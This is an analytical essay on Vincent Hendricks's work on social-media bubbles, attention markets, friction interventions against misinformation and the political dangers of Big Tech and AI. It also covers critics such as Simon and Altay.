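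The centre's founding idea was that bubbles are "information control problems" among people who influence one another. In the University of Copenhagen's *New Centre for Information and Bubble Studies* (2015), Hendricks lists opinion, political, bullying and science bubbles among those it would study. The centre planned to find ways to intervene in "malignant" bubbles, such as unjustified Twitter storms, and to encourage "benign" ones that promote public health or understanding between cultures. According to University Post's *New centre to study likes, retweets and upvotes*, the centre divided its work into formal modelling, empirical studies, mechanism design (working out rules that lead people to better joint outcomes) and public communication.

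The first recruits reflected both halves of Hendricks's career. The University of Copenhagen's advertisement *Two PhD scholarships at The Center for Information and Bubble Studies (CIBS)* sought one student with a background in economics and one in formal methods such as epistemic logic and belief revision. By December 2015 the centre had hired both and was about to take on two postdocs. The Carlsberg grant covered two more PhD students and two more postdocs. Hendricks hoped that other private funders would pay for applied work on science bubbles and interventions. He said in the University of Copenhagen's *Center for Information and Bubble Studies is growing* (2015) that the centre might have 25 to 30 people within about three years.

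The centre's original five years ended in 2020. *The Ministry of Truth*, a later book by Hendricks and Camilla Mehlsen, still describes the centre as "funded by the Carlsberg Foundation" in its author note, but gives no amount or period. The centre's later work deals mainly with online platforms and the market for attention.

### The value of an opinion

In finance, a bubble is usually a price far above an asset's fundamental value. For a share, that value is what its future dividends are worth today. If a share will pay 5 kroner a year for ever and investors want a return of 5 per cent, it is worth 5 / 0.05 = 100 kroner. If it trades at 300 kroner, the bubble is 200 kroner.

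Even here the idea is disputed, because nobody knows what future dividends will be. *The Bubble Triangle*, a chapter from a history of financial bubbles, quotes the economist Eugene Fama as saying that the word "bubble" "drives me nuts". Fama thinks nobody has ever formally defined it.

Hendricks extends the idea to social media by treating a like, a comment or a shared opinion as a small investment. People put in time and effort and expect status, sympathy or influence in return. When many people invest in the same few posts or causes, the value of these can "balloon out of proportion".

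Hendricks judges whether research is valued out of proportion by how well it explains its subject. He quotes the philosopher Philip Gerrans, who calls an original and true explanation "the gold standard of academic markets". A paper on the causes of cancer, for example, is valuable only if it turns out to explain cancer well. That value is much like a dividend, which arrives later and is hard to predict but can eventually be compared with the price.

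Hendricks (2015) gives a different answer for likes and opinions. In *If we over-invest in the social media bubble*, he writes that assets "are not required to have a fundamental value themselves". It is enough that everyone believes that everyone else believes they have value. A day trader cares only whether others will pay more for a company's shares tomorrow, not what the company is worth, and people who trade likes for status behave in much the same way.

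This explains how a price can rise without support, but it removes the standard for judging that the price was too high. If a like has no fundamental value, there is no value for its price to exceed. If its fundamental value is zero, every like is overpriced, including the first, and there is no point at which a bubble begins. Hendricks also describes the traders' situation as pluralistic ignorance, but that term usually applies to people who are wrong about what others think, and a trader who expects others to want a worthless share may be right.

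The centre defines a bubble, without reference to prices, as an "(often) irrational way of collectively aggregating beliefs, preferences or actions" on the basis of social proof and certain market conditions. Social proof means taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right. This definition suits cascades well, but it differs from the financial concept, and the two conflict over benign bubbles. Hendricks's examples in *Bubbles are more than you think* (2016) include climate awareness. In the financial sense, a bubble in climate awareness would mean that people cared about the climate far more than it deserved. He cannot mean this, since his own paper with Michelsen Kjeldahl treats the response to climate change as inadequate.

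Another option is to define a bubble by its shape, as the economic historian Charles Kindleberger did, as a long rise in price followed by a collapse. Researchers could measure the same pattern in retweets. But they could recognise a bubble only after it had burst, and almost any news story that people follow and then forget might count as one.

The analogy works better for opinions about facts. Hendricks warns that "what is true may not go viral", and that viral claims may be false. One can compare the popularity of a claim about a vaccine with the evidence, just as one can compare the price of a share with its dividends. There is no similar benchmark for likes on selfies, although they are among his favourite examples.

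### Guessing dots

One of the centre's experiments used a question with a known answer. In *The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads*, Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard (2020) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to guess the number of dots in an image. Engelhardt designed the experiment, Stærk-Østergaard designed the statistics, and Hendricks managed the project. They collected 11,748 guesses from 6,196 people, who earned a dollar if they came within 10 per cent of the right number.

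The images contained 55, 148, 403 or 1,097 dots. Participants guessed the number one after another in queues called "threads". Some saw no other guesses, some saw the previous one, three or nine guesses, and some saw the one, three or nine highest guesses so far. The researchers used the median, the middle guess, because a few absurd answers distort the average. Among people who saw no other guesses for the 55-dot image, the median was exactly 55 and the average was 2,361.

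| What participants saw | 55 dots | 148 dots | 403 dots | 1,097 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other guesses | 55 | 140 | 300 | 657 |
| The nine previous guesses | 56 | 153 | 400 | 999 |
| The nine highest guesses | 60 | 210 | 887.5 | 3,410 |

Seeing other people's guesses made little difference when there were few dots. When there were many, people guessing alone guessed far too low. Seeing the previous nine guesses brought the median close to the right number, but seeing the nine highest pushed the median to three times the right number. Even in the successful thread on 1,097 dots, only 14 per cent of individual guesses were within 10 per cent of the right number, compared with 10 per cent for people guessing alone.

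In the urn model, by contrast, seeing earlier choices leads people to waste most of their information. The type of answer probably explains much of the difference. Once a cascade begins, a guess of "white" or "black" no longer reveals the colour of the ball a person drew. But someone who thinks there are 1,500 dots and sees guesses of around 700 can answer 1,000, which still conveys some of their own estimate.

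Many participants did compromise in this way. The researchers gave each person a "persuadability" score, which was near 0 for those who ignored the visible guesses and above 0.6 for those who followed them closely. Scores rose when the task was harder and when people saw more guesses. When participants saw only the highest guesses for the harder images, they split more sharply into followers and sceptics. The researchers acknowledge that the score is only an estimate, since someone whose own guess happens to match the others also looks persuadable.

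The experiment is less decisive than it looks from the number of participants. People in a thread influence each other, so a thread of 460 people is in some ways a single observation, and most conditions had only one thread. Two threads in which people saw one previous guess for the 1,097 dots ended with medians of 650 and 750, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The rise from 657 to 999 is larger than that difference, and the jump to 3,410 is far larger, so the harm from one-sided information is the more secure finding. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the effects are also substantial for emotional and political questions, but they did not test any.

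## Attention markets, technology companies and AI, 2016 to 2026

In his later books, Hendricks asks who profits from people's small investments in likes and shared opinions, and how those investments affect politics. He and the philosopher Mads Vestergaard wrote *Fake News* (2017) in Danish. It came out in English in 2019 as *Reality Lost*.

Its central term is "post-factual democracy", which Hendricks and Vestergaard define as a democracy in which misleading but politically useful narratives replace facts as the basis for public debate, opinion and legislation. For example, if voters believe a popular story about benefit fraud that the statistics contradict, and parliament tightens the rules because of it, the law is post-factual even if parliament followed every democratic procedure. It is harder to say when a whole democracy has become post-factual, since politicians have always told misleading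 stories and the definition sets no threshold.

Hendricks and Vestergaard trace the problem to competition for attention. Politicians and media need an audience, and an accurate story has no built-in advantage in getting one.

### From attention to data

Hendricks and Camilla Mehlsen, a Danish expert on digital media, describe this competition as a market in *The Ministry of Truth* (2022). They explained the argument to the podcast host Ethan Zuckerman in Reimagining the Internet's *The Attention Economy with Vincent F. Hendricks and Camilla Mehlsen*. It has five steps:

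1. Information uses up attention. Hendricks takes this from Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, who observed in 1971 that a wealth of information makes attention scarce.
2. Attention becomes engagement, as people who notice a post like it, share it or answer it.
3. Engagement becomes traffic on the platform.
4. Traffic becomes data about what each person looks at and responds to.
5. The platform analyses and packages the data and sells them to advertisers.

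The last step is slightly inaccurate, because the largest platforms mostly keep the data and sell advertisers the chance to reach chosen users. Either way, a platform earns more the longer people stay and the more they reveal.

Hendricks points out that attention is an odd asset, because while he looks at Zuckerman he has none left for Mehlsen, and he can't put it in a bank and earn interest. In that sense it is zero-sum, so what one post gains another loses. This is true of one person at one moment, but over a year platforms can increase the total by taking time from sleep or schoolwork. Mehlsen's example is the Snapchat "streak", which counts how many days in a row two users have messaged each other. If either forgets for 24 hours, they lose the streak, and 14-year-olds told her they had woken at night worrying about it.

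Hendricks also says that people with many followers tend to gain more, so attention follows a power law, in which a few accounts get most of it. For example, if 1,000 accounts were ranked by views, and the second got half as many as the first, the third got a third as many as the first, and so on, the top ten would get 39 per cent of all views and the bottom 500 would get 9 per cent.

Hendricks denies that the market for information is efficient in the way believers in a free marketplace of ideas expect, with good information driving out bad. The five steps suggest a reason, which is that advertisers pay for a view whether or not the post is true. That alone gives neither truth nor falsehood an advantage. Falsehood must also be more engaging to do better than truth, and there is some evidence that it is. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found in 2018 that false news travelled faster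 and further than true news on Twitter.

Zuckerman objected that the old media were unequal too. Newspapers and television gave little room to women, migrants or people of colour, and social media has made it easier to hear them. Hendricks proposed keeping the platforms but restricting their business model, with chronological feeds, generic instead of targeted advertising, and limits on how much data companies may collect. He welcomed the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bans targeted advertising to minors.

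A chapter that compares the platforms to casinos proposes other remedies. A platform could limit how far people scroll, much as a casino could put in windows and a clock. The platform could also send users who don't know its rules back to reread them.

### A quiz before sharing

Hendricks and four colleagues used a computer simulation to examine a version of this last idea called a friction intervention, a small obstacle to posting or sharing online that is meant to slow the spread of misinformation. The preprint *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, and *npj Complexity* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

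The model has 1,000 simulated users in a network where a few accounts have very many followers. Each user's feed holds the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. On each turn, a user has a 50 per cent chance of posting something new and otherwise shares a post from the feed. Every post has two scores between 0 and 1, one for quality, such as accuracy, and one for how engaging it is. The computer draws the two scores independently and makes low scores more likely than high ones, so the average new post has a quality of 1/3. At first, users respond only to engagement, so they are twice as likely to share a post that is twice as engaging.

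Jahn and colleagues then added friction and learning. A user who is about to share has a probability *f* of seeing a prompt and abandoning the share. Because users may learn from a prompt, those who have seen one have a probability ℓ of choosing by quality instead of engagement each time they share afterwards.

Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality, but a little friction combined with learning did improve it. With *f* = 0.1, which stops 5 per cent of all actions, average quality rose to about 0.41 when ℓ was 0.5 and to about 0.47 with perfect learning, the latter an increase of more than a third. Raising *f* further did not improve quality, and very high friction reduced it because the prompts kept stopping users who had learned to choose well.

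The researchers also found that popularity was a poor guide to a post's quality, even in the best case. They measured the rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was about 0 without learning and reached 0.139 at best. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.139 would mean that the better of two posts was also the more popular one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

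Much of this follows from the assumptions. The prompts stop good and bad posts alike, so friction alone could hardly have raised quality. Learning helps because the model defines it as choosing by quality. The finding that so little friction is enough is more informative, but it depends on simulated users never forgetting the lesson. At *f* = 0.1, a user meets a prompt on one turn in 20 on average, so about 95 per cent have met one after 60 turns. After that, more prompts only add friction. A value of ℓ below 1 allows for lapses, but a user is as likely to apply the lesson on the thousandth turn as on the next. Real people who forget would need reminders, so the best amount of friction would probably be higher.

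Jahn and colleagues propose that real platforms show users short quizzes, at random, about the platform's community standards. These quizzes are practical because nobody has to decide which posts are false or which accounts are fake. But they teach rules, whereas the simulated users learn to recognise quality, and someone could define misinformation correctly and still believe a false story about a vaccine.

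No field test had taken place when the journal version came out. In the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), Jahn and Hendricks say they hope a large platform will help them run one, and plan to use a simulated platform if none does.

Results for other kinds of friction are mixed. Jahn and colleagues note that people were less likely to share false headlines when researchers first asked them to explain why a headline was true or false. But Twitter had limited success when it asked users to add a comment before retweeting. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, a paper from Facebook, reports good results from adding friction to sharing in the News Feed. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, also argue for slowing users down and want experiments to find out when it helps.

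### Oil and water

Hendricks has also published on several other subjects. The University of Copenhagen lists *Det helt nødvendige* (2025), about finding a balance in life, and *Sucker Nation* (2026), about what its subtitle calls "trading wits for vanity". *Consuming Ourselves to Death*, a two-page article from July 2025, discusses whether "data for all and everyone" is the solution to misinformation. But much of his recent political writing concerns the people who own the platforms. In the headline of an April 2026 piece for the Danish magazine RÆSON, he wrote that "we have fallen into Big Tech's trap".

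The fullest statement is RÆSON's *Olie og vand* (2026), an e-book of six essays by Hendricks and Mikkel Møller-Sørensen, a philosophy graduate studying at Copenhagen Business School. The title means "oil and water", and the two writers think liberal democracy and the technology industry's ambitions mix just as badly.

Their first complaint is that public space is now privately owned. Democracy needs a place where citizens can argue as equals, and whoever controls that place can steer the argument. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta has 3.5 billion daily users. Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Washington Post* and stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president in 2024.

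Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen extend the argument from public debate to infrastructure. Musk also controls the satellite network Starlink, which Ukraine's army relies on, and in 2022 he refused Ukraine's request for coverage over Crimea. Hendricks had made a similar point about undersea cables in the podcast. The Danish state owns the country's roads so that everyone has equal access to them, he said, but private companies increasingly own the cables that carry the internet.

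An essay from February 2026 gives an economic reason why the companies might resist democratic rules. Moderating content and protecting privacy cost money, so each new right users gain makes them more expensive for the company. The authors compare this with war, where an autocracy can sacrifice soldiers' lives more freely than a democracy, which has to value each one. Platforms likewise do best when users and their data are cheap.

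This explains why a company would lobby against privacy law, but it doesn't show that the company prefers autocracy. For that stronger claim, Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen rely partly on statements by individual owners, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". They also describe the Dark Enlightenment, a movement around the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land that would replace democracy with rule by something like a chief executive. They call it marginal but say that Thiel and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, regularly refer to Yarvin. This is good evidence about a few powerful men, but much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

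The same February essay states that friction has been scientifically shown to curb the spread of misinformation. In Hendricks's own simulation, friction did this only by reducing how much people shared of everything.

### What AI adds

In the last essay in the e-book, from March 2026, Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen ask whether democracy can survive technology and AI. They see AI as the next phase of the industry's expansion, with investment in 2026 alone as large as Sweden's GDP. They accept that AI has considerable potential for research, efficiency and innovation, but they describe four dangers to liberal democracy.

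The first is manipulation: language models and deepfakes allow campaigns to mass-produce political messages and target individual voters more precisely than ever before, which could damage trust in media and institutions. The second is concentration of power, which becomes harder for the public to inspect because a few companies control both the most advanced systems and the data.

Surveillance is the third danger. Governments can use facial recognition and predictive policing to map and restrict what people do, and the authors think democracies will be tempted to do the same. They expect AI to become the preferred tool for rating people as borrowers, patients, policyholders and voters. In their phrase, "all data is credit information". The EU's AI Act already bans some kinds of social scoring, so whether this prediction comes true in Europe depends partly on how well regulators enforce the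 law.

Finally, if an algorithm makes or shapes an official decision, the person it affects may not know who is responsible for an error or a bias. This danger has the least to do with social platforms, since it would arise even if a public authority built the system itself.

All four dangers concern what people and institutions do with AI, and the remedies Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen propose are also political. They call for regulation, transparency and democratic control, and count on courts, free media and parliaments to resist concentrated power. They approve of the EU's technology laws and of fines too large for companies to treat as a cost of doing business, but say that these have not yet stopped the industry from monopolising digital infrastructure. They want Europe to depend less on American companies, and see age limits for social platforms and plans for European infrastructure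 as a start. Most of this addresses the second danger. They do not say who should be responsible for an algorithm's mistake, which any law on the fourth danger would have to settle.

In *Ingen har råd til at tabe AI-kapløbet* ("Nobody can afford to lose the AI race"), Hendricks (2026) compares the AI boom to a game in which companies and nations fear that restraint will make them look soft. He writes that this fear may make the race very difficult to control.

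How hard it is to slow the race depends on which game the companies are in. If each would rather race whatever the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only binding rules will slow them down. If each would hold back as long as the others did, the obstacle is mistrust, and credible promises with inspections might be enough. In that second case, pluralistic ignorance could keep the race going, because companies that privately want to slow down may wrongly believe that their rivals don't.

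### How much harm does misinformation do?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think fears about AI and manipulation are "overblown". In *Generative AI and elections*, they draw on a review of the evidence from the 2024 elections and argue that AI-made falsehoods can sway voters only if people see them and find them persuasive. They doubt that either happens much.

They share Hendricks's premise that attention is scarce but reach a different conclusion. Voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so extra false posts mostly go unseen. Misinformation was also easy to make before AI, since anyone can put a false caption on a real photograph. In their view, demand limits its spread. They quote a review by Budak and others, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and "concentrated among a narrow fringe" of people who look for it.

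If that is right, it also weakens the case for the quiz. The simulated users share bad posts because they have not learned to recognise quality. But people who share a false story because it suits their politics may still want to share it after a lesson on community standards.

The evidence on personalised messages counts directly against Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages written by GPT-4 persuaded people, but tailoring them to the reader made no statistically significant difference. This result is limited because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable. The experiments also tested only single written messages, which a voter can skim and forget, whereas a chatbot can answer the voter's objections one by one.

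One reply from Hendricks's side is that platforms do not pick posts at random. A Shorenstein Center report argues that they already reward outrage and manipulation, and that AI can now supply unlimited personalised content designed to hold attention. If so, AI-made posts could get a disproportionate share of a fixed supply of attention. This is plausible, but the argument is about incentives and doesn't show that voters change their minds.

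The better reply is that persuasion is the wrong thing to measure. In the notes to the RÆSON e-book, Hendricks and Møller-Sørensen cite former Trump strategist Steve Bannon's advice to deal with the media by trying to "flood the zone". They also cite a CNN comment that the aim is "disorientation" rather than persuasion. People who no longer know what to believe may stop holding politicians to the facts, which is close to what Hendricks and Vestergaard meant by post-factual democracy.

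Simon and Altay have considered flooding and are not convinced that it is a general concern. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and those sources would lose their audience if someone caught them using AI to mislead. Simon and Altay accept that flooding is a concern where people are unsure whom to trust or cannot control what they see. They agree that politicians, especially on the radical right, use misinformation for political gain.

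The disagreement is therefore largely about how secure the trusted sources are, so it matters who owns them. Bezos's intervention shows that an owner can overrule a respected newspaper's editors on an endorsement, but it is not evidence that the newspaper misled anyone about the facts. On present evidence, Simon and Altay have the stronger case about AI-made falsehoods in elections, at least while people still have sources they trust.

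Their evidence does not bear on the other three dangers. A police force can misuse facial recognition, and a welfare office can rely on a faulty algorithm, without persuading anyone.
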